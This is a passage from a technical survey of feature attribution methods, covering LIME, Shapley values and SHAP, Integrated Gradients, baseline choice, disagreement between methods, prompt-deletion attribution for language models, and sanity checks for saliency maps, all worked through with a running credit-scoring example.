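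LIME can only express effects in terms of the parts it switches off. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", which no list of patches can explain. They suggest checking how well g fits the sampled copies, which would at least have exposed the 5-point errors in the credit example. In 2016, running LIME with 5,000 copies on a laptop took under three seconds for a forest of 1,000 decision trees and about ten minutes for an image network. Because LIME draws its copies at random, two runs can also give different explanations.

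### Shapley values

Lloyd Shapley, a game theorist, proposed in 1953 a way to divide a group's earnings among its members. To use it for attribution, let v(S) be the model's score when only the features in the set S are present. A feature's Shapley value is the average amount it adds to such sets:

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The sum runs over every set S that leaves out feature i. The factor with the factorials is the chance that exactly the members of S come before i when the features arrive in random order. With two features both chances are ½, which gives the averaged split of the credit score:

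income: ½ × (10 − 0) + ½ × (30 − 0) = 20

history: ½ × (0 − 0) + ½ × (30 − 10) = 10

For the second lender, the guarantor contributes 1 point when it is added before the collateral and nothing when it is added after, so the guarantor and the collateral each get ½.

Deng and colleagues write occlusion and Shapley values as one formula with different weights on the sets of other features. Occlusion puts all the weight on the set containing every other feature. LIME with equal weights agrees with the Shapley values in the credit example only because there are two features. With three, LIME gives each of the four possible sets of other features a weight of ¼, while Shapley's formula gives ⅓ each to the empty set and the pair, and ⅙ to each single feature.

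| Method | Income | History | Total | Runs of the model for n features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 30 | 20 | 50 | n + 1 |
| LIME, equal weights | 20 | 10 | 30 | As many as the user samples |
| LIME, weight halved per removal | 23.3 | 13.3 | 36.7 | As many as the user samples |
| Shapley values | 20 | 10 | 30 | 2ⁿ |

Shapley justified his formula with four axioms: completeness, symmetry, dummy and additivity. Additivity requires that the values for the sum of two games be the sum of the values for each. Only his formula satisfies all four, and Sarpong and Commey sketch the proof. Any v can be written as a combination of simple games, in each of which a particular set of features earns one point if all its members are present and nothing otherwise. In each simple game, the dummy axiom assigns 0 to features outside the set, and symmetry and completeness split the point equally among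 its members. Additivity then determines the values for v.

The axioms for Integrated Gradients divided the applicant's 10a and 20ab in the same way. The guarantor example is the game for the guarantor plus the game for the collateral minus the game for both, so each feature gets 1 − ½ = ½.

Integrated Gradients can still give different attributions, as it did for min(x₁, x₂), because it also uses the model's behaviour at intermediate values, such as half an income, whereas v contains only scores for features that are fully present or fully absent.

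### SHAP and the cost of exact values

Most people who compute Shapley values for a model use SHAP, a software package that grew out of *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017). Lundberg and Lee consider explanations of the form φ₀ + Σ φᵢzᵢ, the same linear form that LIME fits, and show that only the Shapley values satisfy three properties. The first is that the explanation must match the model's score at the input, and the second is that a missing feature must get 0. The third, consistency, is that a feature's attribution must not fall if the model changes so that the feature adds at least as much as before to every set of other features.

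Lundberg and Lee build on a 1985 theorem by Young and argue that its symmetry axiom is redundant here. The thesis *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025) proves uniqueness with a restricted form of symmetry as a separate condition.

KernelSHAP, which works on any model, obtains the values by the same kind of regression as LIME. It replaces LIME's weights with

π(z) = (n − 1) / [C(n, k) × k × (n − k)]

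where k is the number of features present and C(n, k) is the number of sets of that size. The weight is infinite when no features or all of them are present, so the program makes the linear formula match the model exactly in those two cases. For the applicant, this forces the scores to sum to 30. The other two combinations have equal weight, and the program minimizes

(10 − φ₁)² + (0 − φ₂)², with φ₁ + φ₂ = 30

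The solution is again 20 and 10. With four features, each set of one or three features has weight ¼, and each set of two has weight ⅛. Nearly empty sets therefore count as much as nearly full ones, whereas LIME gives them less weight because they are far from the input.

An exact calculation must evaluate all 2ⁿ sets, so each extra feature doubles the work. If one evaluation takes a millisecond, 10 features take about a second, 20 take 17 minutes, 30 take 12 days and 40 take 35 years. Averaging over 100 background applicants to fill in the missing values would multiply these times by 100. KernelSHAP avoids this by evaluating only a sample of the sets, which introduces some random error. Lundberg and Lee found that it reached similar accuracy with fewer runs of the model than sampling random orders did.

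Decision trees allow a shortcut because each path through a tree tests only a few features. TreeSHAP tracks what share of the feature sets leads to each leaf, instead of trying the sets one by one. According to Sarpong and Commey, its running time grows as T × L × D², where T is the number of trees, L the number of leaves per tree and D the depth. For 1,000 trees with 64 leaves each and a depth of 6, that is about 2.3 million steps, whether the dataset has 20 columns or 200.

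### Two ways to leave a feature out

The credit example fills in a missing feature with 0. SHAP instead averages over values that the feature might take, and there are two ways to draw them:

marginal: v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest)]

conditional: v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S]

The marginal version draws values for the missing features from the data regardless of the known values, while the conditional version draws them only from cases that share the known values. The two versions agree if all the features are independent.

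Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, use a very small example to show how far they can diverge. In lending terms, suppose a model returns 1 for a high income and 0 for a low one. The records also say who owns a home, but the model never reads that column. Half the people in the records have a high income and a home, and the other half have neither. For an applicant with both, the sets are worth:

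| Known features | Marginal | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Income | 1 | 1 |
| Home | 0.5 | 1 |
| Income and home | 1 | 1 |

Under the marginal version, income gets 0.5 and the home gets 0. Under the conditional version, learning that she owns a home reveals her income, so each gets

½ × (1 − 0.5) + ½ × (1 − 1) = 0.25

The column receives half the credit even though the model never uses it. This is consistent with the dummy axiom, because the axiom applies to v, and v changes when the home becomes known. Shapley's theorem guarantees nothing about whether f uses the feature.

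Janzing and colleagues conclude that the marginal version is the right one. They argue that an attribution should describe a program, and that the program's inputs cause its output. Setting one input by hand leaves the distribution of the others unchanged, which is what the marginal average assumes. Lundberg and Lee had defined SHAP values conditionally and used marginal averages as an approximation that was easier to compute. Janzing and colleagues argue that this approximation was the correct quantity, and that researchers who tried to improve it made SHAP worse.

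The case for conditional Shapley values is strongest when an auditor wants to find proxies. For example, a lender's model may not take race as an input but still track it through postcodes. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) describe this argument in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, but point out that the attributions then depend on which columns the auditor includes.

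In the credit example, suppose almost everyone in the records has neither income nor history, so that the conditional values of the sets stay close to 0, 10, 0 and 30. If we add a second copy of the history column, knowing either copy is as good as knowing both, and Shapley's formula gives income 23.3 and each copy 3.3. Income's score has risen from 20 to 23.3 and history's total has fallen from 10 to 6.7, although no prediction has changed. Under the marginal version, a copy that the model doesn't read gets 0 and the other scores stay the same.

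The marginal version also has a serious problem, because it creates inputs that could not exist. If the lender adds a column for income times history, the program will run the model on people with full income, full history and a product of 0. No such people appear in the training data, but the model's outputs for them still affect the attribution. Kumar and colleagues cite an attack that exploits this, in which a model discriminates against real applicants but not on the odd combinations that KernelSHAP generates, so its attributions look fair.

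The marginal version seems the better default for an applicant who wants to know what the lender's program did, provided someone checks that the artificial inputs are not driving the result. It would miss what an auditor checking for proxies is looking for. *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) notes that researchers still disagree about whether crediting a feature the model does not read is a fault.

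TreeSHAP offers both options, but its version of the conditional average uses only the training cases recorded in the trees. Kumar and colleagues point out that it therefore assigns zero attribution to any feature the trees never use.

This choice also weakens the argument from uniqueness. In *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) argue that the many ways of setting up the game give such different results that the uniqueness theorem becomes meaningless. They propose Baseline Shapley, which fills in missing features from one fixed baseline, as the credit example does, and prove a uniqueness result for that version.

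### Whether the axioms suit explanations

Critics doubt that Shapley's axioms, which concern groups that share earnings, carry over to feature attribution. They doubt additivity most. Kumar and colleagues say that the sum of two games has no obvious meaning, and they quote a game theory textbook that calls this axiom "not nearly so innocent as the other two". *Feature Importance* (2023) raises a related doubt about completeness, questioning why the importances of interacting features should add up at all. It also questions what a particular Shapley value, such as 7.2, means.

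However, Kumar and colleagues' own example shows a drawback of dropping additivity. The other axioms allow a rule that gives dummy features nothing and splits the score equally among the rest. For the formula 10a + 20b, this rule gives the applicant 15 points for income and 15 for history, when the answer should clearly be 10 and 20. Lundberg and Lee's theorem offers another defence of Shapley values because it uses consistency in place of additivity. A critic who rejects additivity must therefore also explain why a feature's score may fall when its contribution rises.

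The critics have a better case outside additive models. Kumar and colleagues consider a model that multiplies independent features, each of which averages 0. For inputs of 1 and 10, the model outputs 10 and each feature gets an attribution of 5, even though one is ten times larger than the other. The equal split is defensible because setting either feature to its average reduces the output to 0. But it doesn't show which feature would affect the output more if changed slightly.

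Sundararajan and Najmi also object that SHAP can treat interchangeable features unequally. Suppose a model adds two independent features and both equal 2 for some person, but the first averages 1.1 across the population and the second averages 1.9. SHAP gives them attributions of 0.9 and 0.1. Janzing and colleagues reply that this is correct because SHAP explains why the person's score differs from the average score, and the feature further from its own average accounts for more of that difference. Their reply seems right, as long as the reader knows that the comparison is with the average.

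### Misranked features

Researchers in formal logic claim that exact Shapley values can rank features wrongly. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) gives the example of a model with two features, each 0 or 1. If the first feature is 1, the model returns 1. If the first is 0, the model returns −½ when the second is 0 and 1½ when the second is 1.

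For the input (1, 1), the first feature settles the output by itself and the second makes no difference. Yet the average output is ¾ when nothing is known, 1 when the first feature is known, and 1¼ when only the second is:

first feature: ½ × (1 − ¾) + ½ × (1 − 1¼) = 0

second feature: ½ × (1¼ − ¾) + ½ × (1 − 1) = 0.25

All the credit goes to the feature that has no effect on the output at this input. Létoffé and colleagues build similar cases from continuous functions, so the result does not depend on the features or outputs being discrete.

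Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, measured how common such cases are among all 65,534 non-constant functions that turn four yes-or-no features into a yes or no. They call a feature relevant if it belongs to some set of features whose values guarantee the prediction, and no feature can be removed from that set without losing the guarantee. In 61.72% of the functions, an irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one for at least one input. In 1.9%, an irrelevant feature ranked first.

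These percentages count a function if any of its 16 inputs shows the problem. In Marques-Silva and Huang's totals, an irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one for about 10% of inputs and ranks first for 0.16%. Real models also don't resemble a random draw from all possible functions, so neither set of figures predicts how often SHAP misranks features in practice.

In one of their examples, the function returns 1 if feature 1 is 0 and exactly one of the other three features is 1, and returns 0 otherwise. For the input (0, 0, 0, 0) it returns 0, and the zeros in features 2, 3 and 4 guarantee this whatever feature 1 is. But feature 1 gets a Shapley value of 0.17, and the others get −0.12 each. The function averages 3/16 across all inputs and 3/8 across those where feature 1 is 0. Feature 1's score comes from inputs where features 2, 3 and 4 are not all 0, unlike the input being explained.

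Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI*, argue that a feature with no bearing on the prediction should get no importance under any measure. This is their answer to the objection that Shapley values and logical relevance measure different things and so needn't agree. They also prove that the smallest changes that flip a prediction never involve an irrelevant feature.

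The reply rebuts the claim that Shapley values are wrong, since they correctly divide the gap between this output and the average. But it doesn't justify using the scores to decide what to change. A loan applicant who reads "most important" as "the thing to work on" could work for a year on a feature that makes no difference to her application. Occlusion would have served her better in the two-feature case. With 0 as the baseline, it gives the first feature 1 − 1½ = −½ and the second 0.

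*The Explanation Game* (2025) blames the choice of v, so the critics would keep Shapley's formula and change v. They propose setting v(S) to 1 if fixing the features in S guarantees the prediction, and to 0 otherwise. In the two-feature case, this correctly gives the first feature 1 and the second 0.

However, the repaired scores don't reflect the size of each feature's effect. In the credit example, only income and history together guarantee a score of 30, so each gets ½, which omits the 10 points that income earns alone. Létoffé and colleagues compared the repaired scores with SHAP on eleven datasets and reported essentially no correlation between the rankings, but their figures are more mixed. On a scale where 1 means identical top-five rankings, average agreement ranged from 0 for images of handwritten digits to 0.84 for a small dataset of flowers.

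### Removing text from a language model's prompt

Removal methods suit language models that people can reach only through an online service, because they need no gradients. A program keeps the model's answer fixed, deletes one sentence of the prompt, and measures how much less likely the answer becomes:

φᵢ = log p(answer | prompt) − log p(answer | prompt without sentence i)

The model can score a fixed answer in one pass, without generating it again, so the cost depends mainly on how many shortened prompts the program tries. Take a prompt of 2,000 tokens in 80 sentences:

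| Method | Passes through the model | Prompt tokens processed |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion, token by token | 2,001 | 4 million |
| Occlusion, sentence by sentence | 81 | 160,000 |
| LIME, 500 copies with half the sentences removed | 500 | 500,000 |
| Exact Shapley values for 10 long passages | 1,024 | 1 million |
| Exact Shapley values for 80 sentences | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | Out of reach |

At an illustrative price of $2 per million tokens, the feasible rows cost about 30 cents to $8 per answer. That is affordable for investigating a complaint but not for explaining every reply a busy service sends. If the service doesn't report the probability of a given text, the program has to generate several new answers for each deletion and compare them, which costs more.

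Sentence-by-sentence occlusion takes little compute, but it can miss the importance of repeated information. If a prompt gives a date in two sentences, deleting either one changes the output little, so both score near 0 even if the output depends on the date. Methods that delete several sentences at once can detect this dependence.

Removal methods also have to define what counts as missing. BERT's training replaced some words with a special mask token, so a program can use the same token to remove a word. Most chat models have no equivalent, and deleting text can leave a pronoun without its noun or a question without its subject. The score then partly reflects how the model handles broken text.

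Deletion is also harder to use on models that write out their reasoning before answering. If the program keeps the reasoning fixed along with the answer, the model can still read the deleted fact there, so the deleted sentence looks unimportant. If the program has the model reason again after each deletion, the model must generate thousands of new tokens every time, and its reasoning may change by chance even when the deletion had no effect.

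## How the answer depends on the question, the baseline and the method

Shapley values and Integrated Gradients both give the credit applicant 20 points for income and 10 for history, but only if the baseline is an empty application. With other baselines, the same two methods divide her score differently:

| Baseline (income, history) | Baseline's score | Points to explain | Income | History |
|---|---|---|---|---|
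| (0, 0), an empty application | 0 | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| (½, ½), a middling applicant | 10 | 20 | 12.5 | 7.5 |
| (1, 0), full income and no history | 10 | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| (0, 1), no income and full history | 0 | 30 | 30 | 0 |

Both methods give the same numbers in every row, so the baseline alone determines whether income or history ranks higher. An applicant who receives only the last two columns can't tell which baseline the lender used. The lender could name either feature as the main reason for her score without making an arithmetic error.

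The sign of an attribution can also change with the baseline. Suppose another applicant has full income but only half a credit history, and scores 20. His history adds 5 points compared with an empty application, but subtracts 10 compared with an applicant who has full income and a full history. Both statements are true, because half a history is better than none and worse than a complete one.

### Why no baseline is neutral

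A baseline of zero, which often seems a natural way to represent a missing feature, can instead represent an extreme value. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) gives the example of a medical model trained to predict high risk when blood sugar is very low. The model would treat a blood sugar of 0 as a fatal reading rather than a missing one. If a patient's blood sugar really were 0, Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline would attribute none of the high predicted risk to it, just as it attributes nothing to the blackbird's black pixels when the baseline is black.

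Other baselines for images have their own biases. A blurred copy favours pixels that differ from their neighbours, since blurring barely changes smooth areas. Using the image whose pixel values are as far as possible from the original's avoids hiding any colour, but that image contains a lot of information about the original, so it doesn't represent absence. Random noise matches some pixels by chance and hides them.

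Averaging over many random baselines removes the chance matches, but someone still has to choose their distribution. In the credit example, an equal mix of the baselines (1, 0) and (0, 1) attributes 15 to income and 10 to history. If three-quarters of the mix is (1, 0), the attributions are 7.5 for income and 15 for history.

*Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) measured the effect of the baseline on 500 photographs, using a score that rises when the highest-ranked pixels affect the prediction most. Ordinary Integrated Gradients scored 0.156 with an all-zero image, 0.272 with the average colour and 0.304 with a blurred copy. Guided Integrated Gradients, a variant that adapts its path to the image, scored 0.254, 0.332 and 0.288 with the same baselines. The guided variant was clearly better than the ordinary method with an all-zero baseline but slightly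 worse with a blurred one.

Removal methods involve the same choice whenever they fill in a removed region. Schlegel and Hänsch (2026), in *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI*, studied a network that marks flooded areas in satellite radar images. They replaced one patch of an image at a time and recorded how the network's confidence in the flooded area outside that patch changed. They used the same network and images throughout, varying only the size, shape and replacement content of the patches.

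Water usually looks dark on radar, so filling a patch with the darkest value in the image makes it look like water. In maps made this way, the network appeared to rely mostly on dry land. For a group of scenes with wide rivers, filling patches with the average value of dry land made water count as evidence for the flood and land as evidence against it. Shuffling the pixels within each patch reversed both signs, probably because shuffling changes only the arrangement of the pixels and keeps the patch's brightness. It therefore tests the network's use of texture and edges, while filling with the land value tests the effect of removing water.

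### How often methods disagree

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies who used attribution methods. Of the 25, 22 almost always applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. Nearly all thought the raw numbers weren't comparable, since LIME produces coefficients and SHAP produces shares of a score. But they expected the methods to agree on the top features, their order and their signs.

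Krishna and colleagues turned these expectations into six measures. To see how they differ, take two explanations of one loan decision. One gives income +5, debt −4, history +3 and age +1, and the other gives debt −6, income +4, history −2 and age +1. The first four measures look only at the k features with the largest scores, here with k = 3:

| Measure | What it counts | Value here |
|---|---|---|
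| Feature agreement | Share of the top k that both lists contain | 1 |
| Rank agreement | Share of the top k in the same position in both | ⅓ |
| Sign agreement | Share of the top k in both lists with the same sign | ⅔ |
| Signed rank agreement | Share with the same position and the same sign | 0 |
| Rank correlation | Correlation between the two full rankings | 0.8 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | Share of pairs of features in the same order | ⅚ |

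The same two explanations score anywhere from 0 to 1, so "the methods mostly agree" means little unless one knows the measure.

Krishna and colleagues compared LIME, KernelSHAP, the plain gradient, input times gradient, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad. They used enough samples for the scores to settle, so sampling error explains little of the disagreement they found. One of their models was a neural network that sorted 4,937 criminal defendants by predicted risk of reoffending. For 10 of the 15 pairs of methods, the two methods' rankings of the network's features were negatively correlated for some defendants.

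The methods agreed less on text. For a classifier of news articles, most pairs of methods put fewer than 10% of their top 11 words in the same position. On photographs, agreement depended on the size of the features. LIME and KernelSHAP, which scored whole regions, had a rank correlation of 0.90, while Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored single pixels, had one of 0.001.

Part of this pattern follows from the methods' formulas. On tabular data, the gradient agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and input times gradient agreed strongly with Integrated Gradients, but methods from different pairs disagreed strongly. The gradient and SmoothGrad measure only slopes, whereas in the other two methods a steep slope counts for little if the feature is close to its baseline value.

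More recent work has found that attribution methods disagree in medical imaging. *Explainability Methods for AI-Assisted Diagnosis of Lymph Node Metastases in Digital Pathology* (da Silva, 2026) applied versions of LIME, SHAP and Grad-CAM to three networks that detect breast cancer in small images of lymph node tissue. The average overlap between the areas that two methods highlighted ranged from 0.52 to 0.71, where 1 means identical areas.

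The best method depended on the test. Grad-CAM++, a refinement of Grad-CAM, matched pathologists' markings most closely. On the most accurate network, its overlap with the markings was 52% of the combined area, against 46% for SHAP, but the difference was not statistically significant. SHAP did best in a test that hid the highest-ranked pixels and measured the average drop in the network's confidence, which was 0.61 for SHAP and 0.57 for the next-best method. The two tests measure different things, since a network may detect cancer from something the pathologists did not mark.

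da Silva proposes showing pathologists the regions that at least two methods highlight. This would remove some errors peculiar to one method, but agreement can't show that the methods answered the right question. Shapley values and Integrated Gradients agree in every row of the credit table, for instance, and that gives no clue which baseline suits the applicant.

### How practitioners choose between explanations

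In a second study, Krishna and colleagues showed 25 researchers and industry practitioners pairs of explanations for the same defendant and asked which they would rely on. Participants chose KernelSHAP in 66.7% of the disagreements that involved it, but chose input times gradient only 7.0% of the time.

About a third of the reasons participants gave concerned a method's theory or how recent its paper was. Another third concerned which explanation better matched their intuition, and 23% appealed to the convention of using LIME or SHAP for tabular data. Choosing by intuition favors plausible explanations, which makes it an especially poor rule for debugging, where a developer hopes to find out that the model relies on something unexpected.

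Fourteen participants had met such disagreements in their own work. Seven followed personal rules, such as using a favourite algorithm, five had no way to resolve the conflict, and only two tried to measure which explanation fitted the model better. The sample is small, but nobody in the study reported first working out which question each method answered.

### The attribution contract

Text generation adds more choices, which Nguyen's attribution contract sets out in five parts. Their initials spell SCOPE. In the translation of "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir", one possible contract for the word "noir" is:

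| Part | What it specifies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Score | The number that the attribution divides up | The log-probability of "noir" |
| Conditioning | What stays fixed and gets no credit | "Le chien est" |
| Output | The text to explain | "noir" |
| Process | How the model generates text | One token at a time, from left to right |
| Eligible features | What can get credit | The words of the English prompt |

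"Fixed" means that the attribution method doesn't vary the words "Le chien est", though the model still reads them and they still influence its prediction. With Integrated Gradients, they keep their actual values along the whole path. The scores therefore add up to what the prompt contributes given those words, not to everything that influences the prediction.

Under this contract, most of the credit goes to "black". If the French words can also receive credit and nothing is held fixed, most of it goes to "Le chien est". A contract for the whole sentence would add up the log-probabilities of all its tokens and divide the total among the English words.

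Nguyen uses the term "self-attribution fallacy" for the mistake of treating credit on a model's own earlier tokens as an answer about the prompt. Suppose a model summarizes a document and adds a false statement. A developer runs an attribution method on the false word and finds most of the credit on the part of the summary just before it. The developer could easily commit the fallacy here by concluding that the document played no part in the error.

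That conclusion doesn't follow, because the earlier words of the summary may have come from a misleading passage in the document. To investigate the document's role, the developer would have to hold the summary fixed up to the false statement and allow only the document to receive credit. The two contracts can also lead to different repairs, since credit on the earlier tokens suggests changing how the model generates text, while credit on a passage suggests changing that part of the source.

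A masked diffusion model generates text by starting with a sequence of blanks and filling them in over several rounds, rather than writing from left to right. If it completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris", we can ask which words of the prompt led to "Paris", or which round determined that the answer would be Paris instead of another city. The features in the second question are rounds, so deleting words can't test the answer. We have to disturb a round and run the rest of the process again.

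### What happens when one part of the contract changes

Nguyen used OLMoE-1B-7B, a small open language model, to test how much these choices matter. The model answered 120 questions from a public dataset in at most 16 tokens each, and Nguyen divided up the score of each generated token using Integrated Gradients.

When every earlier token could receive credit, the question received only 25% of it on average. The model's own answer received 29%, and the system prompt, which contains general instructions, received 10%. The remaining 36% went to tokens that just format the conversation, especially the one that marks the beginning of the text.

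Nguyen then held the generated tokens fixed and made only the prompt eligible for attribution. This removed the 29% and also changed the order of the prompt tokens. The correlation between the old and new rankings was 0.63, and the two lists of top five prompt tokens overlapped by 56% on average.

Changing the explained score had a similar effect. A language model gives each possible token a raw score, called a logit, and converts the logits to probabilities. One can explain a token's logit, its probability or the logarithm of its probability:

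| Scores compared | Rank correlation | Overlap of the top five |
|---|---|---|
| Logit and log-probability | 0.57 | 60% |
| Logit and probability | 0.62 | 54% |
| Log-probability and probability | 0.47 | 43% |

The last row may seem odd, since a token with a higher probability always has a higher log-probability too. The gradients show what happens. If zₖ is the logit of token k, pₖ its probability, and t the token to explain, then

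∇ log pₜ = ∇zₜ − Σₖ pₖ∇zₖ

∇pₜ = pₜ × ∇ log pₜ

The sum in the first line brings in the competing tokens, so explanations of the log-probability and the logit can favour different words. At any one input, the second line multiplies every feature's gradient by the same number, pₜ, so the ranking stays the same. But Integrated Gradients adds up gradients along a path, and pₜ changes along it. Explaining the probability gives more weight to the parts of the path where the token is already likely, which can reorder the features.

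The choice of what to hold fixed can also determine whether the scores add up to the change in output between the baseline and the real input. Parts of OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model, consist of many small networks (experts), and a router sends each token to a few of them. As Integrated Gradients moves from the baseline to the real input, the router may switch experts. The output then jumps, and the gradients along the path don't include that jump.

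A lender could create the same problem by scoring an income a as 10a if it is below ½ and as 10a + 12 otherwise. An applicant with a = 1 scores 22, and the baseline scores 0. The gradient is 10 on both sides of the jump, so Integrated Gradients attributes only 10 points to income. The missing 12 points are 55% of the change in score, and taking more steps along the path won't recover them.

Nguyen measured this shortfall, called the completeness residual, on 60 of the questions. When the router could switch experts, the median residual was 56% of the change in score at 20 steps, 121% at 50 and 47% at 200. When Nguyen fixed the experts to those chosen at the real input, the residual fell steadily from 37% at 50 steps to 17% at 200.

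Fixing the route makes the scores add up better partly because it changes the question. In the lending example, fixing the route means using 10a + 12 along the whole path. The baseline then scores 12 instead of 0, and income's 10 points account for the whole difference. The explanation no longer includes the 12 points for reaching the better formula.

Nguyen also tested Steerling-8B, a masked diffusion model that fills in blanks in an order that stays fixed during attribution. The residual fell from 26% at 128 steps to 18% at 256 for one version, and reached 13% at 2,048 steps for another. These results fit the idea that switching experts caused the problem in OLMoE, but they are weak evidence by themselves because the two models differ in many other ways.

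Scores that don't add up can still rank tokens usefully. Deleting context tokens in the order given by OLMoE's attributions had more effect than deleting them in random order for 91% of the tokens being explained, and restoring them in that order beat random order for 78%. The size of the residual was only weakly related to how well a ranking did. These results come from short answers and a single attribution method, and the percentages may differ for long documents.

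### Is disagreement harmless when the questions differ?

Many researchers reply to findings like Krishna's that the methods were never guaranteed to agree. Sarpong and Commey hold, as a principle, that a disagreement between two methods is informative about the model only to the extent that the methods share a baseline, a path, a way of perturbing the input and a definition of absence. They regard dependence on the baseline as a fault only if a researcher hides the baseline or presents the result as the one true attribution.

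The reply is right about some striking conflicts. One of Krishna's interviewees saw a clear disagreement between two explanations of a loan refusal, because a bankruptcy counted towards the refusal in one and against it in the other. But the applicant with half a credit history got +5 and −10 for the same feature, and both were correct answers to different questions.

An experiment with known right answers also supports the reply. Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, trained a small network to forecast the Lorenz-63 system, three equations that meteorologists use as a simple example of chaos. From the equations, they calculated what each type of method should produce if the network had learned the system perfectly. The correct values differed for slopes, slopes multiplied by the input, and contributions relative to a chosen baseline, so there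 was no single "true" explanation for all the methods to approximate.

However, Higgs and colleagues also show that a discrepancy can reveal a flaw in the network when the explanation and the reference answer the same question. Their network forecast almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.9999, yet its explanations sometimes differed most from the matching physical reference where its forecasts were best. The network had learned to predict the system without fully learning how the system responds to its inputs.

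The reply can also excuse almost any disagreement. Integrated Gradients and Shapley values divide min(x₁, x₂) differently even when the model, explained score, baseline and features are the same. Sarpong and Commey would say that the methods use different paths and so measure different things. But while a user can have a reason to compare an applicant with an approved one instead of an empty form, it's hard to think of a reason to care whether a calculation changes all the features together or one at a time. If a disagreement counts only when two methods share every such choice, the methods will be nearly the same and will disagree only because of approximation errors.

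*GRANITE* (2026) uses a more practical definition. It fixes the model behaviour to explain and the kind of influence to measure, then counts any difference that comes from how methods mask features or credit interactions. In one example, the feature x₄ enters a model only through the term 2x₄, so it has no interaction effect to share with other features. Marginal averages give x₄ the plain linear effect, while conditional averages add a term because x₄ is correlated with another feature. A user can have a reason to choose one kind of average over the other, unlike with the choice of path.

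Even legitimate differences cause trouble when someone has to act on one answer. *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* (2026) accepts that methods may capture different things, but argues that a clinic needs guidance it can follow and that there is no agreed way to get that guidance from conflicting explanations. This seems right for the practitioners Krishna and colleagues studied, who mostly chose between explanations by reputation, intuition or habit. Disagreement is harmless when it comes from a choice the user understands and someone tells the user which choice produced the scores.

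### What stating the question settles

Stating the question makes it possible to distinguish real conflicts from apparent ones. Sarpong and Commey recommend first checking that two methods explain the same score with features of the same size, then comparing their baselines and their treatment of absent features, and finally estimating the error in each by running it with a larger budget. Only a disagreement that remains after these checks counts as substantive. Several of the language-model tools that Nguyen reviews look like competitors but answer different questions. For example, ContextCite attributes a whole response to sources in the prompt, while tools such as Inseq usually attribute the next token to all earlier tokens.

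The contract leaves the choice of question to the application, and a lender and an applicant may want to ask different ones. Its five parts also don't include the baseline or the rule for dividing joint contributions. Nguyen's experiments used a baseline in which every number representing a token is 0, which may not correspond to any real word. By the same reasoning as in the credit table, a contract that omits the baseline can allow two different top features. A fuller contract would state the baseline and the attribution method. If several models are equally accurate, it would also state which one it describes, because *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) finds that SHAP can give different explanations for models that make the same predictions.

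A test has to match the stated question. Nguyen's rule is to change only the eligible features, hold the fixed parts constant, and measure the change in the score specified in the contract. For a whole response, this means calculating how likely the original response is under the changed prompt, rather than generating a new response, which would answer a different question.

The flood study shows how a test can favour one question over another. Its test removed water by replacing it with the average value of dry land, which is also how the land-filled maps were made. In the scenes with wide rivers, those maps scored clearly better. Removing the top 30% of the regions they picked out reduced the match between the network's prediction and the real flood to about 0.3, where 1 is perfect. With the maps based on the darkest value, the match didn't fall sharply until about 70% of the regions were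 gone.

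## Testing whether attributions are faithful to the model

Nobody knows the correct attributions for a large network, so an odd heatmap doesn't show whether the network or the method is at fault. Researchers therefore make a change whose effect they can predict, for example to the network's weights or the input, and check whether the attribution fits the outcome.

Researchers have found many ways to test whether attributions are faithful to the model. In *Unifying VXAI*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2026) reviewed 362 publications on automatic tests of explanations, sorted the metrics into 41 groups, and found no consensus on which ones to use. Deng and colleagues note that different tests often lead to very different conclusions.

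### Randomizing the model's weights

An attribution that explains what a network has learned should change when the network loses what it learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, used this idea to design two tests for image classifiers. In one, they replaced the trained weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down to the input, and compared each resulting saliency map with the original. In the other, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network until it had memorized more than 95% of the wrong labels. The new network's maps should differ from those of a network trained on the real labels.

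The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed both tests, but Guided Backpropagation, which computes a gradient but sets negative values to zero at every ReLU on the way back, failed. Its maps hardly changed even when all the weights were random, and they resembled the output of an edge detector, which outlines objects without using any model. Deng and colleagues cite a mathematical proof that Guided Backpropagation mostly recovers the input image.

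Integrated Gradients and input times gradient had mixed results. After the weights in several blocks of layers were randomized, the outline of a bird was still visible in their maps, and the ranking of pixels by absolute score stayed similar. But the signs became random, so the correlation between the signed rankings fell to about zero. Much of the similarity comes from multiplying by the input. Black pixels get 0 whatever the weights are, so the map of an object on a black background traces its outline even for a random network. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues, 2021) confirmed that the multiplication carries the input's pattern into the map, and also found that conclusions from images did not transfer directly to text.

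Failing this test is weaker evidence than it first seemed. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, pointed out that a picture of a handwritten digit contains nothing except the digit, so maps for a trained network and a random one may both highlight it even when the trained network's map is right. They designed tasks where the two maps should differ. In one, they joined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name only the object from the espresso's group. Guided Backpropagation passed on this task, highlighting both halves for a random network but only the espresso for the trained one.

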